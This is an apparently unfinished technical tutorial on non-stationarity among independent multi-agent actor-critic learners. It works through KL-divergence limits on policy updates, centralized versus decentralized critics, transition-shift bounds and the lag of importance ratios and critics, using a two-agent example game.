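# Non-stationarity in independent multi-agent actor-critic learning and the use of KL limits on policy updates

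## Background: actors, critics and the distance between policies

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several software agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The simplest way to train a group of agents is to let each one learn from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treat the others as part of its environment. Agents that do this are called independent learners. Because the other agents are also learning, the environment each agent faces keeps changing during training, a problem known as non-stationarity. One way to reduce it is to limit how much any agent's behaviour can change in a single update. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory.

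### One agent, then several

The standard model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r for each step, and a transition probability P(s′|s, a), which is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

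The MDP assumes that the agent's observation reveals the whole state, which Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* is a simplification. Often the observation reveals only part of the state. The agent then does better to act on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far.

Rewards arrive over time, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so γ sets roughly how many steps ahead matter. Three functions describe how well a policy does:

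- the value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy;
- the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on;
- the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state.

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn from the policy, so the advantages of those actions average to zero in every state. The agent should pick actions with a positive advantage more often. All three functions depend on the policy, so they change when it changes, even if the environment stays the same.

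With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. In each state, every agent i picks an action aᵢ, and these actions form the joint action. The transition and reward probabilities depend on the joint action. The agents may all receive one shared reward, or each may receive its own. Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the shared reward as a special case of the setting in which a team tries to maximize the sum of its members' rewards. In competitive games, the agents' rewards conflict and they have no such common total to maximize.

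Agents in a team usually have only local views. The model for that case has an unwieldy name, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines its solution as a joint policy, a set of policies with one for each agent, where agent i acts on its own history hᵢ. The probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities:

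π(a₁, …, aₙ | h₁, …, hₙ) = π₁(a₁|h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ|hₙ)

The product means that, given their histories, the agents draw their actions independently, without first seeing what the others have picked. Where the difference between a state and a history does not matter, s can stand for either.

### One turn of the actor-critic cycle

An actor-critic method trains two things, usually both neural networks. The actor is the policy. The critic is an estimate of the policy's value, written V̂ here. One cycle goes like this:

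1. The agent runs its current policy for a while and stores the states, actions and rewards.
2. The algorithm fits the critic. For each stored step it nudges V̂(s) towards r + γV̂(s′), the reward that actually came plus the discounted estimate for the next state.
3. It computes an advantage for each stored action. The simplest estimate is the temporal-difference error, r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s). If the critic rates the current state at 5 and the next one at 6, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the estimate is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. The step went 1.4 better than the critic expected.
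4. It updates the actor by gradient ascent, moving the policy's parameters along the average of A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s). This makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative ones less likely.

Then the agent collects new data with the updated policy and repeats the cycle. The logic is the same whether the updates come after every step, as in Amato's pseudocode, or after thousands of steps, as in large-scale implementations.

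The cycle assumes a fixed environment in three places. Step 2 averages over many visits to the same state, which makes sense only if the transition and reward probabilities are the same at every visit. Its target also contains V̂(s′), which carries over what the critic learned from earlier batches, so those batches must come from the same environment too. Step 4 then uses advantages from the environment as it was during step 1 to choose a policy that will act in the environment as it is afterwards. The assumption holds for a lone agent in an MDP, because P and r stay fixed while the policy changes, but it fails when other agents are also learning.

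### What the agents share during training

In fully independent actor-critic learning, each agent has its own actor and its own critic, and both take only that agent's information as input. Such a critic is called a decentralized critic. This amounts to running the single-agent cycle once per agent, in parallel. Under Jiang and colleagues' strict definition, agents may not share actions, experiences or network parameters, either during training or afterwards. Amato notes that most such methods still implicitly rely on coordination, because they assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same times on data from the same episodes. Methods that have convergence guarantees lose them without this coordination.

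A second design keeps the separate actors but gives them a centralized critic, which takes in the global state or all agents' histories and actions. The critic is used only during training, so the agents can still act on local information alone. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, actor-critic methods with centralized and decentralized critics are theoretically the same, and that in practice the results are often similar and sometimes worse with a centralized critic, although many people assume that its extra information makes it better. A centralized critic tends to have less bias and is easier to keep up to date when policies change, but it gives each actor noisier updates because the other agents' behaviour has to be averaged out.

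A critic that takes only the global state can also mislead the agents. In Amato's example, a tiger sits behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for noisy clues before opening one. The critic has only two values, one for each door the tiger could be behind. Its estimate stays the same even after ten consistent clues, so listening appears worthless and the agents learn to guess a door. A critic that takes both state and history avoids this problem.

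In parameter sharing, a different kind of pooling, designers train a single network on the data of all agents and use it as every agent's policy. They often train a single critic this way too. The agents can still behave differently because they have different histories, and designers often add an agent's index to its input to encourage this. Amato counts parameter sharing as centralized training because the training has to happen in one place.

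The literature uses "independent" loosely. The best-known method with the label is independent PPO, the multi-agent use of proximal policy optimization, an actor-critic method that discourages large policy changes. Amato writes that its standard implementations, including those behind its impressive results, share parameters and so are "not technically decentralized", though properly decentralized versions can also do well. Jiang and colleagues nonetheless discuss independent PPO among the fully decentralized methods, under a definition that forbids sharing parameters. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone whether the agents in an experiment shared parameters. The difference matters here because one gradient step on a shared network changes every agent's policy at once, whereas agents with separate networks can drift in unrelated directions.

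### Old data and the probability ratio

A method is on-policy if it learns from data that its current policy produced, and off-policy if it can learn from data that some other policy produced. Q-learning, which learns action values and picks the action with the highest value, is off-policy. It commonly stores past experience in a large replay buffer and samples from it repeatedly. Policy-based methods and most actor-critic methods are usually on-policy.

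The line is blurrier in practice. Collecting data is expensive, so implementations often take several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first of them the batch already comes from a slightly older policy. The standard correction is to weight each stored action by a probability ratio:

ratio = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

Suppose that in some state the old policy picks an action with probability 0.1 and the new one picks it with probability 0.2. In 1,000 stored visits to that state, the action appears about 100 times. The new policy would have picked it about 200 times, so each occurrence should be weighted by 2, the ratio of the new probability to the old. If there is only one other action, its ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. With these weights, averages over the old data match, in expectation, the averages we would get if the new policy had chosen the actions in that state. This is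 why actor objectives so often multiply a ratio by an advantage.

The correction accounts for the change in how often the policy chooses each action in a given state, but not for the change in how often it visits each state. It also still uses the old policy's advantages. When the ratios grow large, a few stored actions dominate the average and the estimate becomes noisy.

When agents choose their actions separately, the joint ratio is the product of their individual ratios. If two agents each raise the probability of an action from 0.1 to 0.2, each has a ratio of 2, and the joint ratio for both taking that action is 4. An independent learner can compute only its own ratio because it has no access to the other agents' action probabilities.

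### How far a policy has moved

Capping policy changes requires a way to measure them. In the same example, with one state and two actions, an update moves the probabilities from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8).

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If another agent's reward depends on this agent's action and lies between 0 and M, the update can change that agent's average reward in this state by at most M × TV, provided nothing else changes.

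The KL divergence is the expected log ratio between the two distributions:

KL(old, new) = Σ π_old(a) ln[π_old(a)/π_new(a)]

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ −0.069 + 0.106 ≈ 0.037. Each logarithm is the negative of the log probability ratio, so an agent can estimate the divergence from actions it has already stored.

The order of KL's arguments matters, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the example, the reverse, KL(new, old), is about 0.044. If an action's probability falls from 0.1 to 0, KL(old, new) is infinite, while KL(new, old) is only about 0.105. Different algorithms use different orders. Murphy describes the KL-penalized form of PPO, which uses KL(old, new), alongside a related method for games that uses the reverse, and mentions a 2020 comparison in which switching the order inside PPO made little difference on simulated control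 tasks. For small updates, the two orders give nearly equal values.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states it as a lower bound on KL, namely half the square of the summed absolute differences. That sum is twice the TV, so the bound rearranges to

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.135, above the true 0.1. Capping KL therefore also caps TV, which limits how much the update can affect other agents. Once KL reaches 2, the right-hand side is at least 1, and the bound is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes this before turning to the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), whose right-hand side stays below 1 however large KL gets. Pinsker's bound is tighter for the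 small updates considered here.

However, a small KL still allows large ratios for rare actions. If an action has probability 0.001 under the old policy, a KL limit of 0.01 lets the new policy raise it to roughly 0.0135. The TV is then only about 0.0125, but the action has become more than thirteen times as likely.

What makes KL especially convenient for groups of agents is that it adds up. Since the joint policy is a product, the log of the joint ratio is a sum of the agents' log ratios, and each term in the sum involves only one agent's action. Averaging over the old joint policy therefore gives, in any given state,

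KL(joint old, joint new) = KL(agent 1) + … + KL(agent n)

with exact equality. If two agents both make the move from 0.1 to 0.2, the joint KL is about 0.073, twice 0.037. TV behaves less neatly: the joint TV is 0.17, which is less than 0.1 + 0.1. With ten such agents, the ten separate TVs sum to 1, and a bound of 1 is no information at all. The ten KLs sum to 0.37, and Pinsker's inequality then caps the joint TV at 0.43. The true figure is 0.36.

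The equality depends on the agents drawing their actions separately. It still holds when agents share parameters, because they draw separately once their histories are given. It fails in this simple form if agents choose in sequence and each one conditions on the earlier choices. The equality also holds for KLs averaged over states. It can fail for maxima over states because each agent's largest KL may occur in a different state, which can make the largest joint KL smaller than the sum of the agents' maxima.

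## Why each agent's environment moves when the others learn

In a Markov game, a given joint action in a given state leads to the same next states with the same probabilities and earns the same expected reward throughout training. But an independent learner records only its own action. The apparent transition probabilities and expected reward for that action depend on the other agents' policies, which change as they learn.

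### Averaging over the other agents

Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of every agent except agent i, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) for the joint policy that produces them. Agent i's own action aᵢ does not settle the next state by itself, so the transition probability that agent i faces is an average over everything the others might do. Jiang and colleagues write it as

Pᵢ(s′|s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) P(s′|s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over a₋ᵢ. The same averaging gives the expected reward that agent i faces:

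Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Pᵢ and Rᵢ depend only on P and rᵢ, which the game fixes, and on the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ. While those policies stay fixed, Pᵢ and Rᵢ are constant and agent i faces an ordinary MDP, even if the policies are stochastic. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, conclude that single-agent algorithms suffice in that case. When another agent updates its policy, the weights in both sums change, so Pᵢ and Rᵢ generally change too.

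An opponent can react to an agent's moves without learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate, the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues count this strategy as stationary because its rule does not change over time, even though its actions vary. An agent playing against tit-for-tat faces a fixed MDP if the agent's state includes the previous round.

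The two formulas assume that every agent observes s. With local views, agent i must also average over what the others may have observed, and those probabilities depend on the policies all the agents have been following. Policies then enter the average twice, but agent i's environment still stays fixed if no agent updates its policy.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, stress that non-stationarity is "not an intrinsic attribute" of a cooperative game and enters only with the learning algorithm. A single controller that picked every agent's action in a shared-reward game would avoid the problem, because it would face an ordinary MDP with joint actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that this reformulation preserves the optimal value and the optimal joint policies, but leaves open whether agents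 acting independently will reach one of those policies.

### A game with two agents and two actions

An example in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is small enough to work through by hand. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and there is only one state. The shared reward is 0 if both play 0, 2 if exactly one of them plays 1, and −1 if both play 1. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agents' chances of playing 1. The expected reward is

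2p₁(1 − p₂) + 2(1 − p₁)p₂ − p₁p₂ = 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 5p₁p₂

For agent 1, playing 1 earns 2 with probability 1 − p₂ and −1 with probability p₂, for an average of 2 − 3p₂. Playing 0 earns 2 when agent 2 plays 1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2p₂. These two averages make up R₁, which is agent 1's whole environment, and both depend on p₂.

| p₂ | Value of action 1 (2 − 3p₂) | Value of action 0 (2p₂) | Better action for agent 1 |
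|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Agent 1's best action changes at p₂ = 0.4, where both actions are worth 0.8. Moving p₂ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces agent 1's preference for action 1 from 1.5 to 1.0, but action 1 is still better. A jump to p₂ = 1 makes the other action better, by a larger margin than action 1 had before.

Suppose both agents start by playing action 1 with probability 0.1, which gives an expected reward of 0.35. Each finds that action 1 is better by 1.5 and switches to playing it all the time. Either switch alone would have raised the expected reward to 1.7, but together they lower it to −1. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses this game to prove that simultaneous updates can reduce the return. If each agent then responds to the other's new policy, both switch to action 0 and earn nothing, then both switch back to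 action 1. They continue to alternate and never reach either of the outcomes worth 2.

Part of the problem is that there are two optimal joint actions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that when the optimal joint action is not unique, agents that each choose their part of some optimal joint action can end up with a bad combination. Here, agent 1 can choose 1 based on (1, 0) while agent 2 chooses 1 based on (0, 1), which results in (1, 1).

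The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) emphasizes that this kind of non-stationarity comes from the structured learning of other agents, not from something like random noise. If p₂ jittered around 0.1, agent 1 could average over the jitter and still estimate values of 1.7 and 0.2, because both formulas are linear in p₂. But a learning agent 2 steadily raises p₂ because agent 1 rarely plays 1, just as agent 1 raises p₁ because agent 2 rarely plays 1. Collecting more data under the old policies does not correct for this steady change.

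### From benchmark to research problem

Independent learners were introduced as a baseline. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) compared agents that did not communicate during learning with the same number of agents that cooperated by sharing sensations, episodes or learned policies. Sharing episodes or policies sped up learning but required communication, while extra sensation helped if the agents could use it efficiently. On joint tasks, partners significantly outperformed independent agents, although they could learn more slowly at the beginning.

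By 2017, when Hernandez-Leal and colleagues published their survey, the moving environment had become a research problem in its own right. They write each agent's best policy as a function of the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ, so the target of learning changes when π₋ᵢ does. They sort algorithms into five groups by how they respond: ignore the other agents, forget old experience, prepare for particular kinds of opponent, learn models of the opponents, or reason about opponents that are themselves reasoning. Plain independent learning belongs to the first group.

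*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) covers more recent work on the problem, in which agents use neural networks. Its example is repeated rock-paper-scissors. If agent 1 favours paper, agent 2 learns to play scissors, agent 1 then adapts, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. The remedies it discusses include critics that take every agent's actions as input, models of opponents, communication between agents, and meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly when the other agents change.

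Almost all of these remedies help an agent cope with whatever the others do. Neither survey has a category for methods that slow the others' policy changes, as a KL limit does. The remedy that Papoudakis and colleagues put first, the centralized critic, remains very common, and its benefits are often overstated.

### What a centralized critic cures

The argument for it comes from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), the paper that introduced MADDPG, an actor-critic method in which each agent's critic takes in all agents' actions during training. Once the joint action is given, the policies that produced it have no further influence on the next state:

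P(s′|s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′|s, a₁, …, aₙ)

A stored record of the state, everyone's actions and the next state remains a valid sample of the game's dynamics however much the policies change later. In the two-agent game, a critic that sees everyone's actions has to learn the fixed reward table 0, 2, 2, −1, while a decentralized critic for agent 1 has to learn 2 − 3p₂ and 2p₂, which change with p₂.

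Papoudakis and colleagues go further and write that each agent in MADDPG perceives the environment as stationary. The claim is still current. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), which trains its agents with MADDPG, says that centralized training "recovers the MDP". That holds for one step. The critic's job, however, is to estimate long-run returns, and for a joint action a these satisfy

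Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) π(a′|s′) Qᵢ(s′, a′)

with the sum over next states s′ and next joint actions a′. The joint policy π appears on the right-hand side, so the correct value changes whenever any agent's policy does.

If the agents play the game repeatedly with γ = 0.9, the value of a joint action is its immediate reward plus 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 times the expected reward per round. With both agents at 0.1, the joint action (1, 0) has a value of 2 + 9 × 0.35 = 5.15. After both move to 0.2, the expected reward per round is 0.6 and the same joint action has a value of 7.4, even though the reward table has not changed. In this one-state game, every joint action's value rises by the same 2.25, so their ranking stays the same. With several states, the ranking can change as well, because different actions can lead to states where the other agents' new behaviour matters more or less.

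MADDPG can partly address this by computing its targets with the other agents' current policies, so each update requires access to those policies or to learned approximations of them. The critic still takes time to fit the new targets.

The actor's problem remains even if the critic is perfect. Agent 1 must choose its action without knowing agent 2's, so it weights the entries of the reward table by agent 2's current probabilities. The expected rewards of its two actions are 2 − 3p₂ and 2p₂, as before, and the better action still switches at p₂ = 0.4. Li and colleagues also argue that a centralized critic affects only the direction of a policy update, and that it needs more samples to keep up when other agents change drastically and often.

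The MADDPG argument also requires a critic that takes actions as input, and many centralized critics do not. Amato writes that MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better. MAPPO, or multi-agent PPO, is the centralized-critic counterpart of independent PPO, and its critic estimates a value V(s) from the global state alone. In the one-shot version of the game, that value is the expected reward, which rises from 0.35 to 0.6 when both agents go from 0.1 to 0.2.

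*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier result to state precisely how centralized and decentralized critics are equivalent in theory. If the agents' policies stay fixed, each kind of critic converges to a unique solution, and the decentralized solution is the centralized one averaged over the other agents. But both solutions are specific to that joint policy and become outdated when it changes.

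### Separating an agent's own update from the others'

Since no critic stops the policies from moving, it helps to know how much of the movement comes from whom. Sun and colleagues look at the probability that an agent goes from s to s′ when it follows its policy, and at how this probability shifts when all agents update at once. Let π_old and π_new be the agent's own policies, and let P_old and P_new be the averaged transition functions it faces before and after the others' updates. Adding and subtracting one term splits the shift in two:

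shift = Σ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] P_old(s′|s, a) + Σ π_new(a|s) [P_new(s′|s, a) − P_old(s′|s, a)]

Sun and colleagues call the first sum endogenous, because it comes from the agent's own update, and the second exogenous, because it comes from the other agents' updates. The usual single-agent analysis covers only the endogenous part, because it assumes that P is the same before and after the update, which makes the exogenous part zero.

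The two-agent game has only one state, but we can add a penalty state that the agents enter only when both play 1. The chance of entering it is p₁p₂. When both agents raise their probability of playing 1 from 0.1 to 0.2, this chance rises from 0.01 to 0.04. For agent 1, the endogenous part of the shift is (0.2 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.01 and the exogenous part is 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.02. Agent 2's update therefore causes two thirds of the increase in agent 1's chance of entering the penalty state.

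With more agents, the exogenous part can be split further. If the agents switch from their old policies to their new ones one at a time, the changes in the transition probability after each switch add up exactly to the total shift, because the intermediate values cancel. For example, suppose three agents each raise their probability of playing 1 from 0.1 to 0.2, and they enter the penalty state only when all three play 1. The probability of entering that state goes from 0.001 to 0.002, then 0.004, then 0.008, so the agents contribute 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. These contributions differ only because of the order of switching, which does not affect the total. Since all three agents made the same change, the contributions should not be read as shares of responsibility.

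Sun and colleagues' proof also has a gap when agents have only local views. It sums over the other agents' local states without weighting them by their probabilities. Those probabilities depend on every agent's policy, so an update changes them too. The step-by-step sum remains exact, but a step can then include a change in which local states the other agents are likely to be in, as well as in how they act in those states. The bound below avoids this by holding the full state fixed.

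### How far one update can move the environment

An agent's environment cannot move further than the other agents' joint policy does. Take any state s and any action aᵢ. The TV between the old and new transition probabilities that agent i faces is

½ Σ |P_new(s′|s, aᵢ) − P_old(s′|s, aᵢ)|

summed over next states s′. The proof takes three steps:

1. Insert the definition of the averaged transition function. Each difference becomes a sum over a₋ᵢ of [π₋ᵢ,new(a₋ᵢ|s) − π₋ᵢ,old(a₋ᵢ|s)] P(s′|s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), because P is the same before and after.
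2. Take absolute values inside that sum. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so the total can only grow.
3. Add up over s′. The probabilities P(s′|s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) sum to 1 for every a₋ᵢ, which leaves ½ Σ |π₋ᵢ,new(a₋ᵢ|s) − π₋ᵢ,old(a₋ᵢ|s)|. This is the TV between the others' old and new joint policies.

The bound can hold with equality. When agent 1 plays 1 in the game with the penalty state, it enters that state with probability p₂. If agent 2 raises p₂ from 0.1 to 0.2, this probability rises by 0.1, which equals the TV between agent 2's old and new policies. By the same argument, the expected reward shifts by at most the TV times the gap between the highest and lowest rewards that the others' actions can cause. When agent 1 plays 1, the reward is 2 or −1, a gap of 3, and the expected reward falls by exactly 3 × 0.1, from 1.7 to 1.4.

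Now suppose that each agent keeps to a KL limit δ in state s. KL adds up across agents who draw their actions separately, so the KL of the other N − 1 agents' joint policy is at most (N − 1)δ. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a cap on TV:

shift in agent i's transition probabilities ≤ √((N − 1)δ/2)

With two agents and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is √0.005 ≈ 0.071, so for a given action, the probability of any event at the next step can change by at most about 7 percentage points. With 27 agents, as on one of the StarCraft combat maps that Sun and colleagues use as tests, the right-hand side is √0.13 ≈ 0.36, so the same limit on each agent permits a shift about five times as large.

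Summing the agents' separate total variation distances, as Sun and colleagues do in their proof, would give a bound of 1.84 here, which rules nothing out because a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. A bound derived from the joint KL grows with the square root of the number of other agents rather than in proportion to that number.

The bound is often loose for small groups. Starting from p₂ = 0.1, a KL limit of 0.01 lets agent 2 raise p₂ only to about 0.148, a shift of 0.048, whereas the bound allows 0.071. The bound applies in a given state only if the KL limit holds there. Many algorithms limit only the average KL over states, so the policy can shift by more in a rarely visited state. The bound also covers only a single update. If agent 2 raises p₂ as far as the limit allows every time, p₂ passes 0.4 on the sixth update and agent 1's best action reverses.

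### Measuring how stationary learning is

Li and colleagues turn the same idea into a measure. They argue that earlier methods had inconsistent aims because each targeted a different consequence of non-stationarity, with different indicators, so they measure the cause instead. They define agent i's opponent switching cost as the largest KL divergence between the other agents' old and new joint policies, over all time steps and joint observations. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including a teammate. If the cost is at most δᵢ, learning is δᵢ-stationary for agent i, and the average of the δᵢ describes the whole group. Each δᵢ limits the combined change of all the other agents, so if every agent keeps its own policy change within δ everywhere, δᵢ is at most (N − 1)δ.

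Two lemmas use this measure to bound how much an agent's environment changes. If learning is δᵢ-stationary for agent i, one round of updates changes the agent's transition probabilities by a TV distance of at most 2 ln 2 × √δᵢ, or about 1.39√δᵢ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent's expected reward changes by at most the same amount. The proofs follow the argument above but end with a different constant.

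For transitions, the bound above gives √(δᵢ/2), or about 0.71√δᵢ, which is roughly half of Li and colleagues' figure. For rewards, their constant of 2 ln 2 is slightly too small if KL uses natural logarithms. Suppose another agent raises the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.6, and that action changes the reward from nearly −1 to nearly 1. The expected reward changes by about 0.2, but the KL is 0.0204, so the lemma's bound is only 0.198. Replacing 2 ln 2 with √2, about 1.41, corrects the bound without affecting the rest of the argument.

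Li and colleagues also show that capping the KL of the full joint policy at every joint observation caps every agent's opponent switching cost. This works because the joint KL equals the KL of the others' joint policy plus a non-negative term for agent i's own change. If agents draw their actions independently, the others' KL in a given state, averaged over all agents, is exactly (N − 1)/N of the joint KL. That is half for two agents and 96% for 27, so in large groups the joint cap is only slightly stricter than the same cap on that average. Li and colleagues design their training algorithm around the joint cap, while their regret bound relies on the two lemmas.

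In practice, nobody can check every joint observation, and Li and colleagues say the measure is hard to compute as defined. In their experiments, each agent trains a model to predict the others' actions from its own observations, and Li and colleagues track the gap between these predictions and the others' actual policies as a proxy for non-stationarity.

Even a perfect measurement of how much the other agents change would give only an upper limit on how far the environment moves, because some of those changes may have no effect on it. Li and colleagues describe a group of three in which one agent's actions do not affect the other two. That agent could change its policy completely, and the switching cost measured for the other two would be large even though their environment had not moved. Something similar may happen in real tasks. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation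 of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, found that modelling the opponent improved only minimally on independent Q-learning in the video game Pong. They suggest that a player can return the ball in much the same way however the opponent plays.

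## How outdated data distort the critic and the policy gradient

Independent learners update on data from the old joint policy, then act together under a new one. If both agents in the two-agent game play 1 with probability 0.1 for a batch of 1,000 rounds, and each then raises that probability to 0.2, the batch differs from current play in how often each joint action occurs. In games with several states, it also differs in which states come up. The critic adds further error because its estimates also average over earlier batches.

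### The critic trails a moving value

Let vₜ be the correct value at update t and V̂ₜ the critic's estimate. Each update moves the estimate a fraction β of the way towards the current value:

V̂ₜ₊₁ = V̂ₜ + β(vₜ − V̂ₜ)

The other agents' updates then move the correct value by d. Subtracting the new estimate from the new value gives the lag, eₜ = vₜ − V̂ₜ, one step later:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)eₜ + d

The critic removes a fraction β of the lag at every update and the drift adds d. The lag settles when these two amounts are equal, at

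e = d/β

For agent 1, action 1 is worth 2 − 3p₂. If p₂ rises by 0.01 per update, this value falls by 0.03 per update, and a critic with β = 0.1 ends up 0.3 too high. If p₂ rises twice as fast, the error doubles to 0.6. If the critic starts with no error, its error reaches about 65% of its final size after 10 updates and 90% after 22.

In other words, the estimate is 1/β = 10 updates old. The value of action 0, 2p₂, rises by 0.02 per update, so the same critic underestimates it by 0.2. Together, the two errors add 0.5 to agent 1's estimated preference for action 1. That preference should reverse at p₂ = 0.4, but the estimate reverses only at p₂ = 0.5, so the policy gradient points the wrong way for the ten updates in between.

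This calculation understates the critic's error because it assumes that the critic updates its estimates for both actions every time, whereas an agent learns only about the action it takes. If there is one round per update and agent 1 takes action 1 a tenth of the time, the effective learning rate for that action is 0.01. While p₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 over 30 updates, the value of action 1 falls from 1.7 to 0.8, but the average estimate falls only to about 1.58.

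A larger β reduces the lag but averages over fewer rewards. At p₂ = 0.1, the reward for action 1 has a standard deviation of 0.9. With β = 0.1, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.21. Raising β to 0.5 would cut the lag from 0.3 to 0.06 but increase the noise to 0.52.

The usual solution for a single agent is to let the critic learn much faster than the actor. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2021) explains that the actor is then nearly stationary on the critic's timescale. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for single-agent PPO that includes the squared ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's. This has the same form as the squared lag, (d/β)², since the drift is proportional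 to the actor's step size. But an independent learner can slow only its own actor, and the other agents' updates also move its critic's target.

So far the critic has been moving towards correct values, but in practice it bootstraps: its target, r + γV̂(s′), includes its own estimate for the next state. If that estimate lags by e′, the target lags by γe′, and the steady lag in the current state becomes d/β + γe′. Errors therefore accumulate backwards along a sequence of states.

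In the repeated game the next state is always the same state, so the critic's target contains the very estimate it is trying to correct. The expected reward r equals (1 − γ)v, which turns the update into

V̂ₜ₊₁ = V̂ₜ + β(1 − γ)(vₜ − V̂ₜ)

With γ = 0.9, the effective learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Suppose agent 1 always plays 1 while p₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 over ten updates, so that the long-run value falls from 17 to 14. Over those updates, a critic trained on correct values would fall by about 1.05, but the bootstrapped critic falls by only 0.13. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) warn in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this bias can compound and make learning unstable, depending on the learning rate and how drastically the policies change.

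### One agent's ratio corrects for one agent's change

Agent 1 can weight each of the 1,000 stored rounds by its own ratio, which is 2 where it played 1 and about 0.89 where it played 0. The table compares the result with the full correction.

| Joint action (agent 1, agent 2) | Reward | Rounds in the batch | Weighted by agent 1's own ratio | Weighted by the joint ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 810 | 720 | 640 |
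| (0, 1) | 2 | 90 | 80 | 160 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 90 | 180 | 160 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The last column matches what the updated agents will do. The column before it describes a situation that never occurs, in which agent 1 has changed and agent 2 has not. The joint ratio splits into a part that agent i knows and a part that it doesn't:

joint ratio = πᵢ,new(aᵢ|s)/πᵢ,old(aᵢ|s) × Π πⱼ,new(aⱼ|s)/πⱼ,old(aⱼ|s)

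where the product runs over all the other agents j. Using only the first factor amounts to setting the product to 1.

Omitting agent 2's ratio matters most for the advantage. Agent 1's own ratio is the same in all 100 rounds where it played 1, so weighting by that ratio leaves the average reward for the action at 1.7, although the correct figure is now 1.4. Weighting by agent 2's ratio would give the correct figure by counting the 90 good rounds as 80 and the 10 bad ones as 20. Without that ratio, agent 1's estimated preference for action 1 stays at 1.5 however much agent 2 has changed. If agent 2 had moved to p₂ = 0.5, the correct preference would be −0.5.

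Agents could share their ratios, but they would then no longer be learning independently. In *Multi-agent Off-policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Environments* (2024), each agent repeatedly averages its log ratio with those of its neighbours. Once the averages agree, multiplying by the number of agents gives the sum of the logs, and exponentiating that sum gives the joint ratio. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents need such messages to weight records from a replay buffer, but not when they learn only from their latest experience.

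### Why the full correction is costly

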